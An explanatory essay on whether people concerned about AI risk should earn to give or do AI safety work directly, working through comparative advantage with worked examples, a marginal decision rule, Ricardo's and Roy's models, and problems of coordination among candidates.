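# Comparative advantage and personal fit in choosing to fund or do AI safety work

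## The choice between funding AI safety work and doing it

People who want to reduce the risks from advanced artificial intelligence can contribute labour or money. Some do AI safety work themselves. They study how to keep AI systems from acting against human intentions or helping someone cause a catastrophe, and they try to get companies and governments to use what they learn. Others take better-paid jobs elsewhere and donate part of their salary to fund this work. Someone who could do either can rarely decide from facts about themselves alone, because the value of another worker or donation depends on what everyone else is doing.

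*Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone*, an essay on the forum of effective altruism (a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with their money and careers), models the decision with an imaginary engineer, Alice. She is in her mid-thirties, has a senior software job, donates roughly 10% of her income and is considering a move into AI safety. Suppose someone in her position has two offers and wants to know which would do more to reduce the risk from AI. A software company would pay her $300,000 a year, of which she would donate $90,000. A nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour would pay her $150,000 a year to run the tests, and she would donate $15,000 of it.

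### The work and who pays for it

*AI safety technical research*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, describes a spectrum from empirical to theoretical work. Empirical researchers experiment on current models and spend most of their day programming. They might devise a test for deceptive behaviour, run it, and then look for a way to train the behaviour out. Theorists reason about systems that nobody has built yet, often by proving theorems about properties a safe system should have. AI companies, universities and independent nonprofits employ both kinds of researcher. The jobs are hard to get, partly because the field is short of managers.

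Policy work concerns the rules for how companies build and sell AI. In the United States, people do it in federal agencies, congressional offices and committees, and state governments, and many spend part of their careers doing it at contractors and think tanks. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, putting a policy into practice often limits progress more than thinking of one, so much of the job is drafting language that holds up and moving it between agencies.

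Operations staff handle the hiring, budgets, offices and events that researchers depend on. *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* (2025) is by someone who, after a long career in another industry, became operations director of MATS, a programme that prepares people for AI safety research.

Grantmakers choose which projects receive philanthropic money. This counts as doing the work because the money is usually someone else's and the labour is considerable. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, grantmakers look for possible founders at conferences and in recent papers, write calls for proposals (a single call can bring in 500), talk to people who have worked with an applicant, and decide what conditions to attach to grants. One even travelled abroad to persuade a researcher to leave a corporate job and help run a safety organisation.

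AI safety work has several kinds of funder, which the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* from Manifund, a platform for funding such projects, lists in detail. Coefficient Giving, the largest foundation in the field and the main funder of 80,000 Hours, draws mostly on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company OpenAI. Wealthy individuals such as Jaan Tallinn pay for whole rounds of grants, and pooled funds combine gifts from many donors. AI companies and governments employ their own safety teams and also fund outside research. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has recruited more than 100 technical staff. The institute's *The Alignment Project* lists the backers of its research fund, which include public agencies in Canada and Australia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and several philanthropies.

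A software engineer's donation is small compared with those of major donors. Coefficient Giving looks for partners who give more than $250,000 a year, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors, opens its private funds to people who give over $100,000. Alice's $90,000 falls short of both thresholds. She could still give it to a fund that takes donations of any size, back particular projects on Manifund, or ask an organisation she admires what it would do with the money.

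### Earning to give and direct work

Alice would be earning to give if she took the software job in order to donate. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* now defines the term by three conditions. First, the person takes a job that pays more than they would otherwise have earned and that they believe is morally neutral or positive. Second, they donate a large part of the extra income, typically 20–50% of their total salary. Third, they donate to organisations they think are highly effective, meaning ones that lack money and work on large, neglected problems.

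The condition on the job rules out harmful careers, even when the donations appear to outweigh the harm. 80,000 Hours advises against such careers, arguing that people who think they are the exception are almost certainly wrong. The EA Forum's *Earning to give* defines the term more loosely, as pursuing a lucrative career in order to donate a significant portion of the earnings, and places no limit on the career. The stricter definition is more useful here because it makes the comparison cleaner, since the job itself does little good or harm and nearly all of the effect comes from the donations. It also excludes Alice for now. Giving 10% is generous, but she would hold her job anyway and did not choose it in order to donate.

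Direct work means doing AI safety work oneself, in research, policy, operations, grantmaking or building organisations. The employer does not have to be a charity. A civil servant who writes testing standards, an engineer on a company's safety team and a person who runs payroll for a research group all do direct work.

### Opportunity cost and the margin

In an example from 80,000 Hours, a corporate lawyer whose time costs clients $1,000 an hour volunteers for an hour of minimum-wage labour at a charity. If the lawyer had instead worked another hour at the firm and donated the earnings, the charity could have paid for about a hundred hours of the same labour. Those hundred hours are the opportunity cost of volunteering, which is the value of the best alternative the lawyer gave up. The calculation ignores tax and assumes the firm has another paid hour to offer, but the gap is so wide that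 neither point makes volunteering the better way to help the charity.

Whether the charity needs money or workers is a separate question. Suppose it packs food parcels and already has all the volunteers it has room for. However important the parcels are, one more volunteer would add almost nothing, while $1,000 would buy a good deal of food. If instead the charity has money in the bank but can't find anyone to pack, even at a fair wage, an extra packer would help far more than a donation. Economists call this thinking at the margin, which means asking what one more unit of something would change, given what is already there, rather than how valuable the whole activity is.

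If Alice joins the nonprofit, the field loses $75,000 a year in donations, which is the opportunity cost of her direct work. If she joins the software company, the field loses the testing she would have done. The comparison depends on how much each option adds at the margin. If the nonprofit would otherwise hire someone almost as good, her testing would add only the difference between them. If the organisations she admires already have all the money they can use well, her $75,000 would add less than its size suggests.

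Grantmakers also have to ask how much difference their own work makes, since another funder might have supported the projects they find anyway. 80,000 Hours thinks this happens less often than people assume. The other funder may never notice the project, or may agree to fund it only after the founder has given up and taken another job. But some proposals remain unfunded because earlier funders had good reasons to reject them.

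### Why high pay or research talent does not settle it

Whether someone should fund AI safety work or do it depends on what the other people who might fill those roles could do instead. Safety organisations need funders and workers in some workable proportion, and they need workers with several different skills. Many people consider only their own abilities, and conclude that they should earn to give because they could earn a lot, or do research because they would be good at it. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*, first published in 2018, reports that people 80,000 Hours advises make both arguments, and rejects both because they ignore what others could do.

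The argument from high pay has some merit. One test, suggested on the EA Forum, is whether a person in a lucrative career could fund at least one nonprofit worker as competent as themselves, and 80,000 Hours gives an example of someone who could. Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer at Google, could donate $125,000, half of his salary, at a time when the head of a typical nonprofit earned about $65,000. That was enough for nearly two such salaries. But the test assumes that an equally competent worker is available and lacks only funding, and 80,000 Hours concedes that there may have been no good candidates in the areas Kaufman cared about. The test is also much harder to pass in AI safety because pay is higher. Alice's $90,000 would cover three-fifths of the $150,000 that the nonprofit has offered her.

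Even a donor who passes the test still has to consider how much the other candidate for the job could donate. Suppose the nonprofit has one place, and Alice and Ben would do the job equally well. Alice could donate $90,000 a year from the best-paid work open to her, while Ben could donate only $20,000 from his. Leaving aside anything either would give out of the nonprofit's salary, Alice should earn and Ben should take the place, because the field then gets the same testing and $70,000 more a year. Now suppose the other candidate is Chloe, a trader who would be just as good at the testing and could donate $400,000 a year. In that case Alice should take the nonprofit job and leave the earning to Chloe, even though Alice's salary, skills and generosity are the same as before.

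The example assumes that whoever does not get the place will earn and donate instead, which is a lot to assume of a stranger. But people like Chloe do exist. 80,000 Hours mentions people in direct work who could donate over $500,000 a year if they left it, so even someone with that much earning power might do better to work directly. A reader of *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* drew the opposite conclusion about its author, saying that a 57-year-old with decades of industry knowledge looked like a perfect candidate for earning to give. The reader may be right, but age and industry knowledge are not enough to show it without some idea of who else could have run operations at MATS and what that person could have donated.

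The argument from research talent fails in the same way. 80,000 Hours quotes it as a reason people give for preferring research to operations, which is that they are "pretty analytical". Many people in the effective altruism community are analytical, so the useful comparison is with them rather than with the general public. Suppose a community needs half its members in research and half in operations, but 70% of them are better suited to research. Some of the surplus researchers might then do more good in operations, even though each of them would be better at research. 80,000 Hours warned that the bar for research is higher than it first appears, but it also thought that the need for researchers might be even greater than the need for operations staff, and that anyone with a real chance of success should pursue research.

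People tend to measure themselves against their friends, which can also mislead them. Somebody whose friends are all gifted programmers may conclude that their own programming is nothing special, when most safety organisations would be glad of it. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, an essay that draws on conversations with job applicants at the Centre for Effective Altruism, describes some who thought they should stay in their jobs because they were the best in the world at tuning their employer's obscure database. They had not considered how much that work was needed, and a middling graphic designer in the right organisation can matter more. The essay argues that comparative advantage (roughly, the role a person should take in the best division of roles across a group) misleads people more often than it helps them, because applicants seldom know who else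 has applied.

People still need the information, and that criticism only affects how they gather it. Alice cannot see the other candidates, but the nonprofit's hiring manager can, and Alice loses little by applying and asking. One software engineer who commented on the essay had been learning this way. The engineer's job applications had gone nowhere, while entries in writing contests kept winning small prizes. These results are thin evidence, but they offer some information about other people as well as the engineer, which both arguments lack.

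### Careers that mix the two

Few people have to choose between giving only money and only labour. Many 80,000 Hours staff have pledged to give away 10% of their income while doing direct work. Kaufman left Google in 2022 for a project that monitors wastewater for signs of new pandemics. He and his wife still donate a significant fraction of their income, though far less in total than before, and they now expect most of their impact to come from their jobs.

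Some AI safety jobs pay enough to make such donations substantial. *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* advertised a job for a technical governance researcher at $120,000–200,000, and a tenth of that salary is $12,000–20,000 a year. In November 2026, Manifund listed two engineering posts paying $250,000–350,000 at Survival and Flourishing Corp, which organises grant rounds for Tallinn and others. An engineer who gave away a fifth of that salary would donate $50,000–70,000 a year. This would still be direct work by the definition above, because the engineer would not have taken the job for its salary.

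Donating from a safety job lowers the opportunity cost of taking it, as Alice's $15,000 did when it reduced hers from $90,000 to $75,000. *Beyond the dichotomy*, which collects views on combining work with giving, warns against dwelling on what one could have earned elsewhere and points out that much direct work is well paid by global standards. That is sensible advice for someone who has already taken the job and is deciding how much to give, but someone still choosing between two offers has to make that comparison. A high salary in AI safety reduces what the field loses in donations when an engineer takes the job, but it also raises the price for outside donors of paying somebody else to do it.

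## How comparative advantage divides people between earning and working

Alice, Ben and Chloe were easy to place because they would all do the nonprofit's job equally well. Usually candidates differ both in how good they would be at the work and in how much they could donate, so comparing them takes some arithmetic. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, worked through an example in the organisation's article on comparative advantage, using invented people and units of impact. The numbers have no meaning outside the example, but they show that some plausible rules of thumb are wrong.

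### Two people and two roles

Carlie and Dave can each do research or outreach. The table shows how many units of impact each would produce.

| Person | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

Carlie has an absolute advantage in both roles because she would produce more than Dave in either. Both have their single-player advantage in outreach, the role in which each would have the most impact if nobody else adjusted to their choice.

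Suppose first that the world can use any amount of either kind of work, so a second outreach worker adds as much as the first. Economists call this constant returns. If Carlie and Dave both do outreach, they produce 11 units, and no other arrangement produces more than 8. Each can do what they are best at without knowing about the other.

Now suppose a second person in the same role adds nothing. If both do outreach, the total is at most Carlie's 7. If Carlie does research and Dave does outreach, the total is 2 + 4 = 6. If Carlie does outreach and Dave does research, the total is 7 + 1 = 8. So Dave should do research, even though Carlie would do it better and he is better at outreach than at research.

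Somebody has to leave outreach to fill the research post. Carlie would give up 5 units by moving and Dave only 3, so Dave has a comparative advantage in research.

Even people with identical abilities sometimes have to divide the roles. If Dave were as good as Carlie at everything, either of them could do the research, but one of them still should, since 7 + 2 is more than 7.

A person's comparative advantage depends on who else is in the group. *Comparative advantage*, an online glossary entry from Effective Altruism Concepts, gives the example of a talented programmer who has a comparative advantage in programming relative to most of the world, but perhaps in management relative to the other programmers at her company.

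Todd once faced a choice like Dave's. In the early days of 80,000 Hours, he and his colleague Matt were each considering whether to run the organisation, which needed only one chief executive, or earn money to fund it. They judged that Todd would be better at running it and that Matt could earn more, so Todd became chief executive and Matt earned to give. Todd thinks earning to give might have been his single-player advantage. Comparative advantage was only one of their reasons, since both also wanted work they would enjoy and learn from.

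### Diminishing returns and complementarity

Having exactly one useful post in each role is an extreme case of diminishing returns, where each additional worker adds less than the one before. Diminishing returns are common because people usually fill the most valuable posts first. A research group that needs an economist, a biologist and a psychologist will hire one of each before it hires a second economist.

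Roles can also depend on each other. If a community has plenty of people organising events and nobody publicising them, the events will be empty, and a publicist would be worth more than another organiser. These roles are complementary, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the other. Money and workers are also complementary, because a salary budget is useless without someone to hire and most people cannot work for long without a salary.

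Todd tests both ideas with production functions, formulas that calculate output from inputs. R is the total research talent at work, and O is the total outreach talent. For these calculations, he lowers Dave's outreach from 4 to 3. The table shows the value each arrangement would produce.

| Formula for value | Carlie outreach, Dave research | Carlie research, Dave outreach | Both outreach | Both research |
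|---|---|---|---|---|
| R + O (constant returns) | 8 | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| √R + √O (diminishing returns) | 3.65 | 3.15 | 3.16 | 1.73 |
| R × O (complementarity) | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| √R × √O (both) | 2.65 | 2.45 | 0 | 0 |
| R² + O² (increasing returns) | 50 | 13 | 100 | 9 |

With diminishing returns or complementarity, Dave should do research. With constant returns, he and Carlie should both do outreach. Increasing returns strengthen the case for Dave to join Carlie in outreach, because talent is more productive when more of it is concentrated in one role.

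The change in Dave's outreach score from 4 to 3 matters more than it appears to. With the original 4, the diminishing-returns formula still puts him in research, by 3.65 to 3.41, but R × O gives 7 if he does research and 8 if Carlie does, so the two should swap. When outputs multiply, the ratios between their scores decide who does which job. Dave would be half as productive as Carlie in research and 57% as productive in outreach, so he should do outreach. When each filled post adds its own impact to the total, the decision depends on how much output each person would lose by doing research instead of outreach. Dave would lose 3 and Carlie would lose 5, so he should do research. The same two people can therefore have different comparative advantages depending on how their work combines.

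80,000 Hours suggests that comparative advantage could matter less in large populations than in small teams, though it is unsure about this. One more researcher changes little in a field that already has a thousand, so returns barely diminish from one hire to the next. This reasoning applies less to the complementarity between funding and labor, since even a very large field has to pay its workers.

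### Sixty people and a payroll

Todd imagines a community with 30 people like Carlie and 30 like Dave. Each person can do direct work or earn to give, and each direct worker costs $2 to employ. There are no outside donors, so those who earn to give have to pay all the direct workers' costs.

| Type of person | Value produced in direct work | Money donated when earning |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 3 | $4 |
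| Dave | 1 | $2 |

The group produces more when the Daves earn and the Carlies do direct work, even though each Carlie can donate twice as much as each Dave. If 20 Carlies earn, they donate $80, which pays for the other 10 Carlies and all 30 Daves to do direct work. Together, those 40 people produce 30 + 30 = 60 units. If all 30 Daves earn instead, they donate $60, which pays for the 30 Carlies, who produce 90 units. The second arrangement produces 50% more with 10 fewer people doing direct work.

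No other split produces more than 90 units of direct work. If all sixty people earned, the community would have $180 and no direct work. Moving one Carlie into direct work uses $6 of that, because she stops donating $4 and needs a $2 salary, and it adds 3 units. Moving a Dave uses $4 and adds 1 unit. Each dollar therefore buys 0.5 units of work from a Carlie and 0.25 from a Dave, so the community should move Carlies into direct work until the money runs out, which happens at exactly 30 Carlies.

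### A rule for each person

The same reasoning gives a rule for anyone in the community. Let v be the value of a person's direct work, e the donations they would give up by doing it, and w the cost of employing them. Let λ be the value of the extra safety work that one more donated dollar makes possible.

If the person earns, the community gains e dollars, which are worth λe. If the person works, it gains v but has to find w dollars for the salary, which would have been worth λw elsewhere. Working therefore adds v − λw. The person should work when that is more than λe, or, after moving the salary to the other side, when:

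v > λ(e + w)

Readers who know some optimisation theory can derive this in one step. Let x be 1 for someone who works and 0 for someone who earns. The community wants to maximise the sum of vx, but its payroll, the sum of wx, cannot exceed its outside money plus the donations, e, of everyone who earns. If λ is the Lagrange multiplier on that budget (the amount by which one more dollar would raise the best total), then each person's x is multiplied by v − λ(e + w). The person should work if that quantity is positive, earn if it is negative, and can do either if it is zero.

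Ranking people by v/e, the value of their work for each dollar of donations they give up, can put them in the wrong order because it leaves out the salary. Suppose Grace would produce 1 unit in direct work and could donate only $0.50 if she earned instead.

| Person | v | e | v/e | e + w | v/(e + w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 3 | $4 | 0.75 | $6 | 0.50 |
| Grace | 1 | $0.50 | 2.00 | $2.50 | 0.40 |
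| Dave | 1 | $2 | 0.50 | $4 | 0.25 |

Grace's v/e ratio makes her look far better suited to direct work than Carlie, because she gives up almost nothing. But v/e gives the right order only if workers cost nothing to employ, and Grace's salary is the same as Carlie's for a third as much work. Counting both salaries and forgone donations, a community with $30 could employ 5 people like Carlie and get 15 units of work, or 12 people like Grace and get 12. If money were scarce enough for λ to be 0.45, Carlie should work, since 3 is more than 0.45 × 6 = 2.7, and Grace should earn, since 1 is less than 0.45 × 2.5 = 1.125.

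The rule also changes the calculation for Alice. Moving to the nonprofit would reduce her donations by $75,000 a year, and the nonprofit would have to pay her $150,000 a year. If the nonprofit could otherwise spend that salary on other safety work, the field gives up $225,000 a year. Assuming the post would stay empty without her, she should take the job if her testing would do more good than an extra $225,000 a year in donations.

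Paul Christiano (2013), later a prominent AI safety researcher, reached much the same rule in draft notes. He imagines leaving a project where his work is worth V for an unrelated job with a salary of S, and spending that salary on a replacement. The replacement would do work worth V′ and need a salary of S′ to leave another job. Christiano should leave only if V′/S′ is greater than V/S. V′/S′ is the value a dollar buys at the margin, which is λ. If he would live on the same amount in either job, S equals the donations he could make plus his living costs, or e + w.

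With this version, you don't have to guess λ, but you do have to judge whether the next person the project could hire would be better suited to the work than you are, relative to what each of you could earn elsewhere. It also weakens one argument for earning to give. Christiano describes a talented young person who expects to earn $20 million over a career in finance or technology, and who concludes that this would pay several equally talented researchers for life. But if people of that ability really can earn $20 million, the researchers would be turning down the same money. Some people do turn it down because they love research, but to attract them, the donor has to offer work they love as well as funding.

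### Outside money and the high earner

Todd's community has to fund itself. AI safety has large outside donors, and adding one to the example changes who should earn.

Once all the Carlies are working, Daves move into direct work next, at a cost of $4 each. An outside donation of $40 would let ten Daves stop earning, and the community would produce 100 units. With $120 from outside, nobody would need to earn, because that covers all sixty salaries at $2 each, and the community would produce 120 units. Each outside dollar adds 0.25 units up to $120 and nothing beyond that, because everyone is already working.

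| Outside money | Carlies working | Daves working | Total value | Value of the next dollar (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 30 | 0 | 90 | 0.25 |
| $40 | 30 | 10 | 100 | 0.25 |
| $120 | 30 | 30 | 120 | 0 |

At exactly zero, gaining a dollar and losing one have different effects. An extra dollar adds 0.25 because a Dave can spend part of his time on direct work. A lost dollar subtracts 0.5 because a Carlie has to spend part of hers earning. Such jumps are normal in a model with only two kinds of people. *Beyond Ricardo* (Costinot and Vogel, 2014), a survey of trade models with the same structure, describes how the boundary of what an economy can produce has kinks when there are few types of worker and becomes smooth as the number of types grows. In a field with many kinds of people, λ would fall gradually as money arrived.

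Helen, a new member of the group, would produce 3 units in direct work, the same as a Carlie, but could donate $20. Suppose outside donors have given $4, so one Dave is already working. If Helen earns, her $20 pays for five more Daves to move into direct work, which adds 5 units. If she works, she produces 3 units, but the working Dave has to go back to earning half-time to cover her $2 salary, which loses 0.5 units. Her direct work therefore adds only 2.5 units, so she should earn. (With no outside money, it would add only 2, because a Carlie would have to cover her salary.) The rule gives the same answer, because λ(e + w) is 0.25 × 22 = 5.5, which is more than the 3 units she would produce by working.

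Once outside money covers every salary, including Helen's, the answer reverses and she does more good by working than by donating. Her donation would buy nothing, but her work would still add 3 units. Her abilities are the same in both cases, and only the amount of money available to the community has changed.

Helen should switch to working a little before the outside money covers everyone, because a donation as large as hers uses up the good opportunities. With $100 from outside, her $20 pays for the last few Daves to work, so earning is still better. With $110, the community produces 120 units whether she earns or works. If she earns, all the others work and $10 is left over. If she works, three Daves have to earn to meet the payroll, and her 3 units replace theirs. Above $110, she should work. The formula with λ is exact for people whose money and salary are small compared with the whole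 budget, but someone like Helen has to compare the community's total output in each case.

As the field gets more money, Grace would move from earning to direct work before Dave, and Helen would move last, because a unit of her work costs the community over $7 in salary and lost donations. A field with more money should therefore have fewer people earning to give, and those who remain should mostly be people who could donate a lot relative to the value of their direct work. If Helen's work were worth 10 units instead of 3, she should do direct work even at λ = 0.25, despite her earning power.

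### Ricardo's countries and Roy's fishermen

The idea is much older than effective altruism. In "On Foreign Trade", a chapter of his 1817 book on political economy, David Ricardo compared England and Portugal. In his example, England needs 100 men for a year to make a certain quantity of cloth and 120 to make a certain quantity of wine. Portugal needs 90 for the same cloth and 80 for the same wine. Portugal needs less labour for both, but its advantage is larger in wine.

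If each country makes one quantity of each good, England needs 220 men and Portugal needs 170. If England puts all its men into cloth and Portugal puts all its men into wine, they make 2.2 quantities of cloth and 2.125 of wine. That is more of both goods than before, and trade can leave both countries better off. England gives up only 0.83 quantities of wine for each quantity of cloth, while Portugal would have to give up 1.125.

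Ricardo applied the idea to individuals in a footnote. One of two men is better at making both shoes and hats, by a third for shoes and by a fifth for hats, so he should make the shoes and the other man should make the hats. The funding example works the same way, with direct work in place of shoes and earning in place of hats. Carlie does three times as much direct work as Dave. When the community counts salary as well as donations, having her earn instead of work makes a difference of $6, compared with $4 for Dave, which is only 1.5 times as much. Her lead is larger in direct work, so she should do direct work.

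Ricardo's principle is also why the corporate lawyer should donate an hour's earnings rather than volunteer for an hour. *Money*, an essay on the rationality forum LessWrong, allows two exceptions. A lawyer who cannot get more paid work may do better to volunteer, and a charity that needs a lawyer can use one who gives it a solid block of legal work.

In a 1951 paper on the distribution of earnings, the economist A. D. Roy modelled how workers choose an occupation. Each worker has some skill at both hunting and fishing but can do only one. In the lecture slides *The Roy Model*, Taber (2015) explains that a worker multiplies the number of rabbits they would catch by the price of rabbits, does the same for fish, and chooses whichever pays more. Honore and Heckman (1990), in *The Empirical Content of the Roy Model*, describe this as the pursuit of comparative advantage in a free market. They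 show that under Roy's original assumptions about skill, it leaves earnings less unequal than randomly assigning people to occupations would.

The rule v > λ(e + w) has the same form as the one in Roy's model, with λ as the price that converts dollars into direct work. Roy's model can therefore help answer whether the people who would be best at direct work should do it, which the two-type example cannot. In Taber's version, the answer depends on which skill varies more in proportional terms and how closely the two skills are correlated. If better hunters are always better fishermen too, but fishing skill varies much more, the best hunters will fish and the worst will hunt.

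The same could happen in AI safety, where the people who would do the best research might also be able to earn the most. They should then earn to give if e + w varies proportionally more between people than the value of their research does, and do research if the value of research varies more. In Todd's example, Carlie's work is worth three times Dave's, but her e + w is only one and a half times his, so she works. Her donation alone is twice Dave's, but the ratio is smaller for e + w because it includes a salary for each of them.

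Sorting also makes it hard to predict how someone would do in a role from the results of people already in it. Hotz (2011), in *The Roy Model of Self-Selection*, explains that the difference in average earnings between hunters and fishermen does not show what a hunter would earn by fishing, because the two groups chose their occupations for a reason. Similarly, when the Daves are funding the Carlies, the average person earning to give donates $2, but a Carlie who took that as an estimate of her own donation would be wrong by half.

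Roy's workers see the price of fish and respond to it, whereas people choosing between funding and doing AI safety work see salaries, which may have little to do with λ or the value of their work. 80,000 Hours points out that in an efficient market for impact, where pay matched a job's social value, people could take the job that paid most. Without such a market, somebody has to estimate λ and the value of people's work, and the best division of roles also depends on people changing their plans when others do.

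### What the model assumes

Unlike the people in Todd's example, nobody in practice knows the value of everyone's work. 80,000 Hours notes that you can judge your fit for a role by knowing where you stand among the people who do it, but to judge your comparative advantage you also need to know how well other members of the community would do in all of their options. It therefore recommends starting from single-player advantage and adjusting when there is good evidence about other people. Some errors partly cancel in v/(e + w). An engineer who overrates their own ability, for example, will probably overestimate both their future salary and the value of their research. An error about λ does not cancel, and it can put a whole group of people in the wrong role.

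The model also treats every dollar as the same, but a donation's value can depend on the donor's taxes. *Comparative advantage in the talent market*, an essay on the EA Forum, mentions donors who trade donations across countries so that each can use a tax exemption, which would be pointless if a dollar went equally far wherever it was donated from. Donors also disagree about what to fund. Christiano observes that if someone an organisation wants to hire chooses to earn instead, the organisation cannot count on receiving the money, because that person may come to prefer another charity. Because the model covers a single year, it also leaves out the flexibility of money. A donor can save or redirect money when priorities change, which is much harder to do with ten years of specialised experience.

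Finally, the example assumes that the community can employ anyone it can pay, for the same $2, and that the tenth Dave adds as much as the first. But new staff need managers and training. Christiano argues that a worker who gets two-thirds as much done as another can be worth much less than two-thirds as much to an organisation, since both take up a manager's time. A strict limit on hiring would change the answer. Suppose the community's managers could supervise only 30 people. The 30 Carlies would fill those places with no outside money, and extra donations would fund no more work even though 30 Daves were still available. Helen could not help by earning, and if she did the same work as the Carlies she would only replace someone just as good, so she would have to learn to manage.

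## When other people's choices should change yours

Real people choose their own roles, unlike Carlie and Dave in Todd's example, and one person's best choice can depend on whether others will adjust to it. With one useful post in each role, the best arrangement puts Carlie in outreach and Dave in research, for a total of 8 units. 80,000 Hours then supposes that Dave will do outreach whatever Carlie does. Carlie would now add 2 units in research and none in outreach, so she should do research.

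This assumes that Dave already has the outreach post and will keep it. If the employer hasn't chosen yet and would prefer Carlie, she should apply, because she alone would produce 7 units in outreach, more than the 6 that she and Dave would produce together if she did research.

Responsiveness is how much other people change their choices because of yours, and it is usually partial. Suppose Dave has the outreach post, and Carlie thinks there is a probability p that he would move to research if she committed to outreach. If he moves, their total is 8. If he stays, the total is 4, all of it from his work. Committing to outreach gives an expected total of 8p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 4p, while choosing research gives a certain 6. Carlie should choose outreach only if p is more than one half.

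Alice's choice also depends on responsiveness. The plan was for her to take the nonprofit job and for Chloe, who would be just as good at the testing, to earn and donate $400,000 a year. But Chloe might keep trading and donate nothing. If Alice takes the job, the field can expect $400,000 times the chance that Chloe donates it, compared with $90,000 from Alice if Chloe takes the job. So Alice should take the job if the chance that Chloe donates is above 22.5%. That is easy to believe of a friend who has donated for years, but much harder to believe of a stranger who answered the same advertisement.

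80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* contrasts the single-player approach, which treats everyone else's choices as fixed, with a "portfolio approach". Someone using the portfolio approach lists the best opportunities open to the whole community, works out who would ideally take each one, and looks for a move that brings the community closer to that allocation. No community is so responsive that everyone would switch to any worthwhile job, but 80,000 Hours thinks the approach still changes many career decisions when people are only partly responsive.

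You can plan this way without believing that a community is itself an agent. In *Doing good together*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves accepts that some of the best ways of doing good need deliberate coordination, but she thinks an account that includes only individual agents leaves out nothing fundamental.

### Why charities cannot rely on prices

According to 80,000 Hours, a group's responsiveness depends on three things. Its members must find out what the group needs, whether from conversation, surveys or hiring managers' decisions. They must be willing to act on what they learn, and people who care mostly about their own job satisfaction won't. They must also roughly agree on what is worth doing, because someone who thinks your work is pointless has no reason to accommodate it.

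Markets can work with much less agreement. Ricardo's English merchants only need to look at the prices, and don't have to know how many men it takes to make wine in Portugal or care how the Portuguese are doing.

Salaries in AI safety are a poorer guide because donors and governments pay for the work on behalf of the people who would benefit from safer AI. Employers also find it hard to judge the quality of research or management before they pay for it. One proposed remedy is a market in certificates of impact. People who had already done some good would issue certificates for it and auction them to donors, so they could earn more by doing more valuable work. When 80,000 Hours wrote about comparative advantage, no such market existed on a significant scale.

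Without useful prices, the AI safety field responds unevenly to its own needs. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, and over 60% named a specific fieldbuilding project (one that brings people into the field or helps them find a role) as one of the most important influences on their path. Many people evidently respond to recruitment. But the survey covered only people who had joined, and responding to a recruitment programme is different from responding to another person's career choice.

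*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of material on hiring, found almost no public information about what policy organisations need. It also reports that fieldbuilding jobs are hard to fill. Students who run university AI safety groups are natural candidates, but most want to be researchers, partly because technical jobs usually pay better.

Some organisations try to redirect people. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* reports that Kairos, which supports those university groups, has worded its decision emails to nudge some applicants towards options that might suit them better. Kairos also tries to encourage applicants who might read too much into a rejection.

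### Two people who can talk to each other

Coordination was much easier for Todd and Matt when they divided the running and funding of 80,000 Hours between them, because they knew each other and each was willing to take the role the other left. Todd (2017) writes in *How Can We Best Work Together As a Community?* that 80,000 Hours would never have existed if both had earned to give, and that it would have struggled to raise money early on and grown more slowly if both had worked there. Instead, Matt became one of its largest early donors and also provided the first funding for several other charities.

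The two men's comparison was also unusually easy, because each was better than the other at one role. Carlie was better than Dave at everything, so they would have had to compare how much better she was at each thing.

A third person makes the problem much harder. Suppose Alice has offers for two jobs. If she takes the first, Ben will take the second, but if she takes the second, Chloe will take the first. Alice has to know how good Ben and Chloe would each be, and what each would do if left out, though she may never have heard of either. The number of possible assignments also grows quickly, from two for two people in two roles to more than 3.6 million for ten people in ten roles.

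People who guess wrong can do harm. Todd has seen someone turn down a job because they thought another person would fill it anyway. Someone else did take it, but only by leaving a job that was about as important. Hiring managers can sometimes prevent this, and 80,000 Hours reports that they already try to avoid hiring people who could do far more good elsewhere.

### Choosing a comparison group

Someone who doesn't know the other candidates has to compare themselves with a group, and the result depends on which group they choose. Friends are usually too narrow a group, as they were for the programmer whose friends were all gifted. *Comparative advantage in the talent market* argues that people often make this mistake because they spend most of their time with others like them.

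People also compare themselves with candidates who don't exist. In *Some stories about comparative advantage*, Kuhn discusses why so few effective altruists tried to interest people unlike themselves in the movement. He suspects that each of them pictured someone like their most outgoing friend and left the work to that person. But the movement had hardly any people like that, so almost nobody did it.

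Kuhn thought the same mistake might explain why the Centre for Effective Altruism was having trouble hiring. It had five openings and was offering $1,000 for a successful referral, about 4–5% of a typical starting salary there. The bonus is weak evidence of a shortage because, as one reader pointed out, even a slightly better employee is worth more than $1,000 over several years. But William MacAskill, a co-founder of the centre, replied that it was struggling to find good enough people.

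Kuhn once ignored his comparative advantage. He helped run an effective altruism group at Harvard even though he expected to be terrible at it, and its first year was chaotic. But the group survived long enough for better organisers to find it and take over.

The right comparison is with the people who might take the role, so the group can differ between options. Large international organisations can hire good development economists who have never heard of effective altruism, so an economist considering such a job should compare themselves with the whole profession. AI safety organisations can usually hire finance and legal staff from outside the field, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, but programme managers usually need to know the field already. An accountant who wants to work in AI safety is therefore competing with other accountants, while a programme manager is competing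 with the much smaller group of people who know the field.

When Alice considers earning to give, she should compare her earning power only with that of people who might fund AI safety or work in it. Plenty of bankers earn more than she does, but most of them will never donate to the field, so they don't make her donations any less necessary.

Many people belong to more than one community, such as AI safety and effective altruism. They should consider the members of both, and 80,000 Hours suggests giving more weight to the community that is more responsive and closer to their own aims. The economy as a whole barely responds to anyone's wish to make AI safer.

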